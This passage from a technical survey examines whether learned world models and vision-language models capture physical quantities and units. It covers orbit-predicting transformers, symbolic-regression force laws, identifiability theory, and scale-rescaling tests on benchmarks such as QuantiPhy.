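They also added errors to an otherwise perfect model's predictions while leaving its encoding of the state intact. Probes still recovered every quantity perfectly, but the reward fell. These results show that a model can have wrong dynamics even when probes succeed or the reward is high. The simulations were small and deterministic, so the results don't establish that larger models fail in the same way.

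### What training can determine

A latent variable is identifiable if every perfectly trained model, meaning one with the best possible training score, recovers it, apart from some stated ambiguity such as its sign.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved such a result for LeJEPA, the training method behind LeWorldModel. It makes the latent states of successive observations as similar as possible while keeping their distribution Gaussian. Suppose the true variables z are independent and Gaussian, and each evolves as

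z(next) = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × random noise,

with the same ρ between 0 and 1 for all of them. The best score then requires the learned variables to equal Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Any nonlinear distortion makes successive latent states less similar, so training rules it out. It cannot rule out a rotation, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction. Each learned variable can therefore be a weighted sum of all the true ones.

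Real mechanical systems rarely satisfy these assumptions. One of them, listed in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), is that each variable evolves separately, but a body's next position depends on its current velocity. Klindt and colleagues also proved that no distribution other than the Gaussian gives the same guarantee. In *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026), Dobrin and Chmiel, who propose a rival architecture, calculated the best possible LeJEPA representation for seven physical systems without training any networks. A linear readout recovered about 90 percent of the variation for smooth systems and 99 percent for chaotic ones, which were closer to Gaussian. So a linear mixture may be a good approximation even where the theorem does not apply.

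*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the remaining rotation based on which parts of the observations each variable affects. If one variable moves a cup and another moves a knife, each affects its own set of pixels, but a mixture of the two affects both sets. DSReg estimates how the observations respond to each latent variable, then searches for the rotation in which the observations depend on the variables in the fewest places. Zheng and colleagues proved that this recovers every variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations and their effects cannot cancel. In simulated and rendered scenes, DSReg matched a method that used the true labels to find the rotation.

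Position and velocity are a difficult case for DSReg. A single frame doesn't show velocity. With pairs of frames, the second frame depends on position x and velocity v only through x + vΔt, where Δt is the time between frames. A change in v can therefore cancel the effect of a change in x on the second frame, and the theorem excludes this kind of cancellation. The position in the second frame, which combines x and v, could then look as simple as the position in the first.

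Even a perfect result would not restore the units, because the theory treats every variable as standardised.

### How a mixture responds to a change of units

The argument in the rest of this section does not come from these papers, but follows from the rules for changing units.

Suppose a latent variable is z = ax + bv, where x is a position, v a speed, and a and b are fixed weights in the network. If new units multiply every length by α and every time by β, then x becomes αx and v becomes (α/β)v, so

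new z = α(ax + (b/β)v).

If only the unit of length changes, β is 1 and z is multiplied by α, as a length would be. But if z mixes position and speed, so that neither a nor b is zero, changing the unit of time does not multiply z by the same factor for all positions and speeds.

For example, suppose an internal variable z is a body's position plus its speed. A body at 3 metres moving at 2 metres per second gives z = 5, and so does one at 1 metre moving at 4 metres per second. If time is measured in minutes instead, the speeds become 120 and 240 metres per minute, so z becomes 123 for the first body and 241 for the second, and no single conversion factor can turn 5 into both.

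The mixture may still have a physical meaning. If b is 1 second instead of the pure number 1, then x + bv is the body's position one second from now, assuming its speed stays the same. The network then has a dimensional constant built into its weights, like the network that learned how bodies fall on Earth.

Mixing position x and speed v in one latent variable, z = x + v, doesn't necessarily lose information. If a second latent variable is w = x − v, then (z + w)/2 is the position and (z − w)/2 is the speed, so a model that stores z and w can predict as well as one that stores x and v. If one latent variable fails the dimensional consistency check, the failure shows only that the variable is not a single physical quantity by itself.

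### A test that estimates dimensions

The same reasoning suggests a way to estimate the dimension of an unlabelled latent variable. The method uses active rescaling because a model that learns from video has no units to convert.

1. Train the model on simulated systems with a wide range of sizes, speeds and masses, so that the test stays within its training range.
2. Copy each test system, multiplying all masses by λ_M, all lengths by λ_L and all times by λ_T. Every other quantity must change as its dimension requires. Gravity, for example, changes by λ_L/λ_T². In PokeWorld, drag changes by 1/λ_T and stiffness by λ_M/(λ_L^½ λ_T²), because the contact force there is stiffness times indentation to the power 3/2.
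3. Keep the camera and frame rate the same, and record each latent variable at corresponding moments in the original and the copy. A moment t seconds after the start corresponds to λ_T t seconds in the copy.
4. Fit the exponents p, q and r in log |new z / old z| = p log λ_M + q log λ_L + r log λ_T.

A latent variable that is proportional to a speed gives the exponents (0, 1, −1) in every state of every system. For a mixture of position and speed, the ratio changes from state to state, so no single set of exponents fits.

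Fitting several latent variables together can undo a linear mixture. Take z = x + v and w = x − v again, and make everything happen half as fast, so that λ_T = 2. Speeds halve and positions stay the same, which gives

new z = 0.75z + 0.25w,
new w = 0.25z + 0.75w.

A tester who knows nothing about x and v can estimate these four coefficients from the recorded numbers. The sum z + w stays the same, while the difference z − w halves. Since ½ = 2⁻¹, the time exponent is 0 for the sum and −1 for the difference, as expected for a position and a speed. In general, the eigenvectors of the coefficient matrix give such combinations, and the eigenvalues give their scale factors. The fit must also include any constant offset, because a position measured from an arbitrary starting point does not simply double when all lengths double.

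### Where the test fails

A latent variable can represent a quantity without being proportional to it. If it stores the square of a length, it scales like an area. If it stores the natural logarithm of a length, doubling the length adds about 0.69 to the variable instead of multiplying it, so the fit in step 4 fails even though the variable determines the length exactly. A tester should also look for constant shifts. Logarithmic storage is a realistic possibility, since Tan, Xu and colleagues trained their probes to read the logarithms of mass and stiffness. More complicated distortions might produce neither a constant factor nor a constant shift.

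The test also cannot distinguish between quantities of the same dimension. Frequency and damping rate both have the dimension T⁻¹, so the exponents would not show which of SciNet's two pendulum variables was the frequency and which was the damping rate. If the two quantities were mixed, the joint fit could not separate them either, because they would change by the same factor. Similarly, a mixture of kinetic and potential energy would have the same exponents as either one alone. A model that stores only dimensionless groups would give exponents of zero throughout, although these groups may be all it needs.

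If every mass and every force doubles, the motion in a video stays the same. A model that receives only video must therefore give a mass exponent of zero, even if it has learned to compare the masses of two objects. PokeWorld avoids this problem because the models also receive the force commanded at the finger, which provides a scale for mass. Length and time also need scales, as they did for the falling balls in generated videos. A fixed camera or an object of known size can set the length scale, and a fixed frame rate can set the time scale.

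None of the studies described here ran this test. Tan, Xu and colleagues came closest by measuring how predictions depend on mass, drag and stiffness, but they did not rescale whole systems. A tester could check one consequence of dimensional consistency on the models they have already trained, which predict both 4 and 16 steps ahead. An object that starts gliding at speed v₀ covers the distance

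v₀(1 − e^(−γt))/γ

in time t. With a drag of 1 and 16 steps, γt is the same as with a drag of 4 and 4 steps, and both values of drag lie within the training range. If both objects start at the same speed, the predicted distance should therefore be exactly four times as long in the first case. The score of 1.04 does not settle this, because it compares different amounts of drag only at 16 steps.

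## The force law implied by a transformer trained on orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict a planet's position. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the Sun. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits accurately also learns the force behind them.

### A network that predicts orbits

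The transformer's training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems with one to ten planets each. The orbits measured 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun), and the stars had 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The simulation left out the forces between planets because planets are so much lighter than stars. Each solar system became a sequence of 1,000 positions. Half of the sequences used weekly intervals and half used six-month intervals, with a marker at the start to show which.

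The researchers rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values between −50 and 50 AU. Each rounded coordinate served as a token, the equivalent of a word in a language model, for a total of 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move so little between readings that repeating the last position would reach about 0.998, but the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that method. For predictions 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

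### The inductive bias probe

An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to learn some functions rather than others when several fit the data. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's state consists of the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. If the transformer organises orbits by this state, it should quickly learn any new quantity that depends only on the state and produce similar outputs for similar states.

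Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

1. Choose a random weighted sum of the six numbers in the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer (train it further) on 100 examples labelled with this sum.
3. Record its predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 different datasets.

For two inputs i and j, the probe then computes

I(i, j) = −average of (prediction for i − prediction for j)²,

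where the average runs over the 100 fine-tuned copies. A value near zero means that the copies treat the two inputs alike. An "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, provides the values for comparison.

The transformer did poorly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. However, the measure depends on units because it adds lengths, speeds and masses together. In AU and solar masses, a position can be as large as 42 while a planet's mass is at most 0.001, so mass would barely affect the sum without standardisation.

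Vafa and colleagues found a possible explanation in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves made legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. When they fine-tuned one of these networks to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Training on the next move does little to make a network distinguish such boards.

### Fine-tuning on forces

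As a direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system from its orbit, giving it the true force vector at 1 percent of the positions. They scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. The transformer's predictions for the remaining positions were poor in both direction and size.

For a larger test, they used about 10,000 systems with one planet each and had the network predict only the size of the force. Then they ran PySR, the symbolic regression program described earlier, to find a formula for the network's predictions in terms of the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and their distance r. They did this for five samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies. None of the five formulas resembles Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r².

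As a control, an oracle predicted each force from the two most similar states in the training data. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search can find the law when the predictions are good.

### The units of the five formulas

Newton's law needs G in front to give a force. PySR's formulas leave out such a constant factor, and we can give it whatever units make the result a force. The table shows what else goes wrong, taking distances in AU and masses in solar masses:

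| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor | Unit error | Scales needed to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | subtracts a number from a length; adds an inverse length to a mass | 0.24 AU; 1 AU; 1 AU × solar mass |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | cosine of a mass | 0.46 solar masses |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | sine of an inverse mass | 0.48 solar masses |
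| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | adds a length, a number and an inverse mass | 1 AU; 1 solar mass |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | exponential of a mass | 1 solar mass |

All five formulas are dimensionally inconsistent if their constants are pure numbers. They become consistent if the constants may carry units, but only because each formula gets its own length or mass scale. Several of these scales are exactly 1 AU or 1 solar mass, the units of the data. A law of gravity containing them would give the Sun's mass a special role in every solar system. Newton's law needs only G, which has the same value in every sample.

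The unit errors tell us more about the search than about the transformer. Vafa and colleagues let PySR use sines, cosines and exponentials and did not restrict units. A unit rule would have removed the errors without making the transformer's predictions any better. It could even have produced the right answer for the wrong reason. If G is the only constant with units, dimensional analysis requires

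F = (Gm₁m₂/r²) f(m₁/m₂),

so the search would return an inverse-square law however bad the predictions were.

### How far the formulas describe the network

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same test set, and the predictions came from one fine-tuned network, which is a single fixed function. At least some of the disagreement between the formulas must therefore come from the search that produced them.

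The formulas are further evidence that PySR was probably fitting noise. Planet masses in the simulation lie between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ solar masses. Over this range, the second formula is practically constant, while the fourth oscillates extremely fast. For a planet of 10⁻⁵ solar masses, 1/m₁ is 100,000, and raising the mass by 0.01 percent changes it by 10, enough to take the sine through more than a full cycle. The network is very unlikely to follow such oscillations.

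The comparison with the oracle also has a weakness. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, which is Gm₂/r², and the star barely moves, so the coordinates contain almost no information about the planet's mass. Yet the force is proportional to that mass, and the masses vary by a factor of 10,000. The oracle received the masses, while the transformer had only the coordinates and two labelled forces from each test orbit, which the researchers had included in the training data. Even a network that computed accelerations perfectly could have predicted the forces poorly.

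Two other results are less open to this objection. In the solar-system test, scaling each planet's forces to a maximum of 1 removed the effect of its mass, and the predictions were still poor. The second result comes from a transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies then move visibly around their common centre of mass, so the ratio of their distances from it gives the ratio of their masses, and the period gives their total mass. PySR's formula for this network was m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong and takes the exponential of a length.

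### The same task for language models

Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of the task to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and gave the size of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the missing values without being told that the numbers were forces.

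A model that treated the numbers as gravitational forces could predict the rest from just one, because the masses stay the same within a system. In the example prompt, the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 27.0 AU from the sun. At the last position, 25.6 AU away, it must be (27.0/25.6)² times as large, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were still poor, though newer models might do better and five systems are a small sample.

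### A scaling test based on Kepler's third law

The transformer's training data allow a more direct test of dimensional consistency. None of these papers ran it, but it follows from Kepler's third law, which relates the period T of an orbit to its size a and the star's mass M:

T² = 4π²a³/(GM).

If an orbit becomes s times as large around the same star, its period becomes s^(3/2) times as long. Six months are about 26 weeks, so we choose s^(3/2) = 26, which gives s ≈ 8.78. For a planet like Earth:

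| | Original orbit | Enlarged orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 AU | 8.78 AU |
| Period | 1 year | 26 years |
| Time between readings | 1 week | 26 weeks |
| Readings per orbit | 52 | 52 |
| Force on the planet | F | F/77 |

The two sequences of positions have the same shape, but every coordinate in the second is 8.78 times as large. A model that applies one law of gravity to both should therefore predict the same next position, multiplied by 8.78 for the second sequence. The test works for any original orbit between 0.3 and 4.8 AU, because the enlarged orbit then stays within the training range.

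This is an active rescaling, because the second planet really is farther from its star. But lengths grow by a factor of 8.78, times by a factor of 26, and masses stay the same, so the numerical value of G is multiplied by 8.78³/26² ≈ 1. The numbers are the same as if someone had described the original orbit in smaller units of length and time.

Rounding limits the precision of the comparison. The coordinates are rounded to the nearest 1/70 AU, which can shift a position by up to 0.007 AU. Multiplied by 8.78, this shift becomes 0.06 AU, so disagreements smaller than that should not count against the model.

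A model that fails the test uses different rules for the same motion at different sizes. A model that passes may still not represent a force, because it could fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along it at the speed implied by those positions. A tester should therefore also fine-tune the model on forces and check that the predicted force falls by a factor of 77, as the inverse-square law requires. A force inversely proportional to distance would fall only by a factor of 8.78.

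The transformer trained on pairs of bodies is better suited to the force test because the masses can be inferred from its input. It can also be used to test how force depends on mass. If both masses become eight times as large and the orbit twice as large, the period stays the same, so the positions again trace the same shape at the same time intervals. The force should then be 8 × 8/2² = 16 times as large.

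### Training changes that make forces readable

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the transformer's failure partly to its use of tokens to represent positions. A network has to learn from data which tokens stand for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read each token's coordinate from the internal representation of the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, and the R² was only about 0.86. In that representation, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds, which would make distances hard to compute.

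Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer continuous coordinates instead of tokens. Small errors then built up from step to step, until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network more robust, and it predicted orbits better than versions that used tokens.

The transformer still did not represent forces precisely when its input was the previous 100 positions. A linear probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With only the last two positions as input, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The researchers call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so choosing the most accurate predictor would not have selected the network that represents forces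 precisely.

The equation of motion explains why two positions have this effect. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

A network that receives only two positions must compute the acceleration, because two positions alone don't show how the path curves. This restriction builds in the assumption that the next position depends only on the present position and velocity, but it doesn't specify an inverse-square law.

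The task was also simpler than the original one. Every orbit had the same time step and GM = 1, so the acceleration depended only on position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, GM varied by a factor of ten, so two positions would not determine the third. The Newtonian network has one value of GM built into its weights, like the earlier network that learned to predict falls on Earth. It therefore cannot be used to find how force depends on mass, and its data contain no matching pairs of orbits for the scaling test.

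### Whether fine-tuning erases the force

In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original transformer had encoded the force and that fine-tuning destroyed it. They repeated the experiment and fitted a linear probe to the frozen network. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the network had made the force easier for a linear probe to recover. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's correlation was about −0.9.

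Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system but not the five formulas, because for those Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on stars of many different masses.

The formulas from the frozen network are not clearly Newtonian either. Internò and colleagues list three candidates for the size of the force:

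- 1/(1/r + 1.16)
- sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48))
- 0.1/r² plus a sine term, which they describe as residual noise

The first expression increases with distance everywhere, and the second increases over most of the solar system. The third contains the correct power of r but not the product of the masses. All three fail a strict unit check. A force readout from the network may therefore correlate highly with the true force without following the law of gravity.

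Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, changed the original training and got better force predictions after fine-tuning. Their network predicted positions relative to the star, and an added training target linked each body's internal representation at one reading to its representation at the next. They measured the cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces, which is 1 if the directions agree and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.54 on the planets of our solar system, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary transformer. When the star's mass doubled, the values fell to 0.41 and 0.27.

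Even 0.54 is low, since the input contains the positions of both bodies and the force points from one to the other. Direction also can't test units, because it doesn't depend on the masses or on G. Christou and colleagues leave the effect of mass on the size of the force to future work. Their data, like the original data, include two time intervals, so the Kepler scaling test would work on their models too. The ratio of the intervals is 25.7, so the enlargement factor is about 8.7.

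### A graph network with Newton's laws of motion built in

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) recovered the law of gravity from real observations three years before the transformer experiment. It used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies, consisting of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The model was a graph network, in which each body is a node and each pair of bodies is a connection between two nodes.

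Each body's node has one number, v. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes their two values of v and the displacement between them and returns a vector. The model applies this vector to one body and its negative to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides by that body's v to get its acceleration. By Newton's second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so the vectors act as forces and the values of v act as masses. Training adjusts the network and the values of v until the accelerations match the observations.

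Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on the small network that computes the forces. The best formula was Newton's law, with a fitted value of G close to the true one. The search could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the paper describes no rule requiring consistent units. The formula's dimensional consistency therefore came from the fit, although the designers had decided in advance which numbers would act as masses and forces.

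The learned masses had an average error of about 9.1 percent. Replacing the small network with the formula and refitting the masses reduced this to 1.6 percent. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

Errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies.

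### Why orbits give masses only up to a common factor

The acceleration of body i is a sum over all the other bodies:

aᵢ = Σ Gmⱼ (rⱼ − rᵢ)/|rⱼ − rᵢ|³.

Every mass in this sum appears multiplied by G. If we multiply all the masses by k and divide G by k, every acceleration and every orbit stays the same. The forces become k times as large, but a model trained on positions and times has no force data.

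Dimensional analysis also shows that orbits can determine GM for each body and the ratios between masses, but not G or any single mass. Positions and times contain no unit of mass, so they can determine only quantities without one. G has dimensions L³M⁻¹T⁻², so mass cancels in the product GM, leaving L³T⁻².

Lemos and colleagues removed this freedom by setting the Sun's v to 1, so their learned masses are fractions of the Sun's mass and their value of G depends on that choice. Converting the masses to kilograms requires measuring gravity between bodies of known mass, as Henry Cavendish did with lead balls in 1798. The fine-tuned transformer similarly relied on force labels for the scale of the forces, which it could not have learned from orbits alone.

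## Whether vision-language models follow a change of scale

A video from a single camera determines lengths only up to a common factor, just as orbits determine masses only up to a common factor. An object of width w at distance Z from the camera has an image of width fw/Z, where f depends on the lens. If w and Z both become ten times as large, the image stays the same. A film of a billiard table therefore looks identical to a film of a table ten times as large, shot from ten times as far away, with the balls rolling ten times as fast.

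A vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text, cannot get a speed in metres per second from the pixels alone. It can recognise an object such as a billiard ball and assume its usual size, or it can use a length given in the question. Changing the given length shows which it does.

### From a reference length to an answer

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,355 questions about 569 short videos. Each question gives one real-world reference (a size, a speed or an acceleration) and asks for another quantity. One example on the benchmark's project page (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the diameter of the billiard balls as 57.4 millimetres and asks for the speed of the orange ball.

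Suppose a ball is 41 pixels wide in the video and the orange ball moves 300 pixels per second. Each pixel then covers 1.4 millimetres, so the speed is 420 millimetres per second, or 42 centimetres per second. The orange ball covers 7.3 ball diameters per second, and this ratio comes from the video alone. In general,

answer = ρR,

where ρ is the supplied reference and R is a ratio that the video determines. If we multiply ρ by a factor α, the correct answer is also multiplied by α. With a diameter of 574 millimetres, the orange ball moves at 420 centimetres per second.

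The relation also holds when the reference is a speed or an acceleration, because the frame rate fixes the time scale and only the unit of length is left to choose. Durations and pure ratios can't be used for this test because they don't change with α. Designers can build the relation into a network as units equivariance, but a general vision-language model has to learn it.

### What accuracy scores leave open

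Li and colleagues score each answer against ten tolerances, from 90 percent error down to 5 percent, and report the share it meets. An answer that is 15 percent off meets eight of the ten, and one that is double the true value meets none. The best of 21 models, GPT-5.1, averaged 53.1 percent. People who watched the videos and estimated by eye averaged 55.6 percent.

On 161 questions about motion parallel to the image, Li and colleagues removed the video and kept the text. GPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 39.0, so it could get much of its score from the text alone. They then restored the video and multiplied the reference by factors from 0.001 to 700. Scores fell from 56.1 to 15.4 for GPT-5.1, from 60.9 to 29.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 50.1 to 34.0 for Qwen3-VL-32B. They conclude that the models rely mainly on remembered typical sizes and speeds.

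Most models did worse when Li and colleagues guided them through the calculation, asking in turn for the reference in pixels, the scale, the target in pixels and the final answer. GPT-5.1's score fell to 27.7. Errors in the early steps carried through to the end, which suggests that measuring the video is itself a weak point.

The response slope shows how much a model's answer changes with the reference scale, which a fall in accuracy does not. If the reference grows a hundredfold, an answer that stays the same scores zero, and one that grows 25-fold meets only two of the ten tolerances.

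### The response slopes of eight models

Tan and colleagues, whose rescaling test an earlier section introduced, measured this slope for eight models on 159 QuantiPhy questions. They multiplied every supplied length, speed and acceleration by factors from 0.01 to 100:

| Model | Median slope | Questions with slope below 0.5 | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 0.01 | Accuracy at α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
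| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 16% | 29.5 | 23.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.90 | 29% | 52.6 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 30% | 50.2 | 29.5 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.83 | 33% | 40.1 | 17.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.71 | 35% | 27.3 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 38% | 42.0 | 20.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.71 | 38% | 43.5 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.69 | 39% | 45.4 | 21.7 | 17.8 |

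Every model was most accurate when the reference had its true value. Four of the eight models had a median slope of about 0.7. At that slope, a tenfold increase in scale multiplies the answer by 10^0.7, or about 5. A model that correctly gave 42 centimetres per second for the orange ball would then give about 210 instead of the correct 420.

The median does not show the wide spread between questions. A model that was perfect at the true scale and had a slope of 0.7 on every question would give answers four times too large at α = 0.01, so its accuracy there would be zero. The real models scored 17 to 30 percent, so they probably follow the reference closely on some questions and hardly at all on others.

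A model can follow a change of scale and still measure inaccurately. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest slope but was one of the two least accurate models at the true scale.

The slopes were lowest where a model is most likely to recognise what it sees. Pooled over all eight models, the median slope was 0.42 on internet footage and 0.93 on rendered clips with the background removed. It was also 0.42 when the question gave a speed or acceleration and asked for a size. With an acceleration as the reference it was only 0.09, so a tenfold change in the acceleration changed the answer by a factor of about 1.2. Tan and colleagues suggest that remembered sizes interfere with the use of the supplied number. Acceleration is also harder to measure from a few frames than speed, so a model that fails to measure it may give a typical size instead. These groups are small, with 29 questions on internet footage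 and 25 with an acceleration as the reference.

A low slope could also occur because a model reasonably rejects a stated width of more than a metre for a billiard ball. To rule this out, Tan and colleagues instructed the models always to trust the reference, even when it differed from typical values. When GPT-5.1 was told in another test that a car was 5,670 metres long, it calculated consistently from that number. On the QuantiPhy project page, Li and colleagues describe this as a failure to notice an impossible scale, although it was the correct behaviour by the standard of the response slope.

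Tan and colleagues ran the tests in August 2026, but none of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026. The QuantiPhy Challenge (2026), a NeurIPS competition, has announced its winners, but it ranked entries only by accuracy on the original questions, so a winning system could still ignore an unusual reference. The organisers write that the top model "collapses entirely under counterfactual prompts", but GPT-5.1's answers still followed much of the change, with a slope of 0.71.

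### Why the camera distance must change too

More than half of the 159 questions also give distances from the camera. In those questions, changing only the reference contradicts the video.

Tan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the 90 questions with camera distances. The median slope was 0.14 when they changed only the reference and 0.76 when they changed the distances as well. Most of the apparent failure in the first version of the test came from questions with no correct answer.

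In their own test, Li and colleagues changed only the reference. The test is still valid because its questions are about motion parallel to the image and give no camera distance. On the rest of QuantiPhy, the same test would make models look much less responsive to scale than they are.

### The same length in another unit

Tan and colleagues also rewrote the reference in another unit, such as 10 millimetres instead of 1 centimetre. Nothing about the scene changes, so the answer should stay the same, and the new unit doesn't introduce an implausible size.

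| Model | New unit | Same answer | Answer changed by more than a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | millimetres | 13% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | kilometres | 19% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | millimetres | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | kilometres | 29% | 48% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly here despite its slope of 0.94. The two results are compatible because the slope comes from a line fitted over a 10,000-fold range of scales, and errors of a factor of two barely affect it.

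Some of the changes in the answers may have nothing to do with units. Commercial models can return different answers to the same question even at their most predictable setting, and a model may measure the video differently each time. Repeating the unchanged question would show how much the answers vary on their own.

Results on text-only problems suggest that unit conversion itself is not the main difficulty. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, gave open-weight models 1,000 word problems about lengths and volumes, then restated the quantities in smaller units, such as 200 centimetres for 2 metres. Accuracy stayed about the same for the Qwen3.5 models and fell from 99.7 to 97.1 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. But Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0 to 69.9 percent, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. The video test used different models, so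 the comparison is only suggestive.

### Stating a law and using it in metres

A model might answer badly in metres because it doesn't have the right physical law. Tan and colleagues tested this with simulated scenes in which they changed one parameter at a time. For example, a block that starts at speed v and slides to rest under friction travels a distance

d = v²/(2μg),

where μ is the coefficient of friction. Doubling the speed makes the distance four times as long, and changing the mass has no effect.

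In one version, the question stated all the parameters and asked by what factor the outcome would change. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right factor in 86 percent of the cases where the outcome should change, and Qwen3-VL-8B in 84 percent. Both models answered correctly in all 87 cases where it should not change.

In the other version, Tan and colleagues gave the models a reference length but no value for gravity or any speed, and asked for the outcome in metres. They made only changes that should not affect the outcome, such as using a heavier block, and compared each model's answers before and after, so a constant measurement error would cancel. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer still changed by more than 10 percent in 95 percent of cases, and Qwen3-VL-8B's in 77 percent. The typical change was about a factor of two.

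Tan and colleagues conclude that the two models have learned the laws but don't apply them when the answer must be in metres. The first version shows that the models can produce the right scaling law from a written description. The second version's results are less clear, because a measurement error cancels only if the model makes the same error twice. If it estimates the stopping distance separately each time, its answers could differ by a factor of two even if it correctly treats mass as irrelevant. The same control, repeating the question, would settle this too.

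Asking for the ratio R and multiplying by the reference afterwards did not solve the problem either. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 27.3 to 14.0 percent. Its ratios also depended on the reference, although the video alone determines R. When the reference became ten times as large, the reported ratio fell to about an eighth of its previous value, almost as if the model had kept its answer in metres fixed and divided by the new reference.

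### Training a model on the relation

The relation between reference and answer can also serve as a training signal, because it gives the correct change in the answer without anyone knowing the correct answer. Tan and colleagues call their method Equivariance Self-Distillation, or EquiSD. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question with the original reference and record its answer.
2. Multiply the reference, any camera distances and the recorded answer by the same factor.
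3. Fine-tune the model to give the new answer to the new question.

If the model's original answer is 38.4 centimetres per second, its training target is 1.92 when the reference is 20 times smaller and 768 when it is 20 times larger. If the original answer is wrong, all the targets are wrong by the same factor.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, on simulated projectiles, collisions, pendulums and ramps. Fine-tuning took 32 minutes on a laptop. They then tested it on simulated sliding blocks, a kind of scene absent from training, and compared several versions of the method:

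| Training answers | Scale of questions and answers | Slope | Accuracy at α = 1 | Average accuracy over five scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | – | 0.66 | 27.7 | 20.8 |
| model's own | original only | 0.71 | 29.3 | 25.9 |
| model's own | questions rescaled, answers fixed | 0.06 | 30.8 | 17.0 |
| model's own (EquiSD) | both rescaled | 0.94 | 36.0 | 30.0 |
| exact, from the simulator | original only | 0.18 | 37.1 | 18.8 |
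| exact, from the simulator | both rescaled | 0.92 | 35.2 | 34.8 |

Training on exact answers at the original scale produced the best accuracy at that scale but lowered the slope from 0.66 to 0.18. The model probably learned the typical sizes and speeds in the simulations and used the reference less. A developer who checked only accuracy on ordinary questions would have missed the drop in slope.

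EquiSD also worked at six scales absent from training, two of them outside the training range, with a slope of 0.96. On QuantiPhy, without further training, it raised the slope from 0.33 to 0.57 and average accuracy over the five scales from 17.1 to 23.4 percent. Training on exact simulator answers, rescaled with the questions, gave an average accuracy of 23.9 percent. But most of EquiSD's accuracy gain came from unusual scales. With the true reference, which a user would normally supply, accuracy rose only from 29.8 to 31.1 percent.

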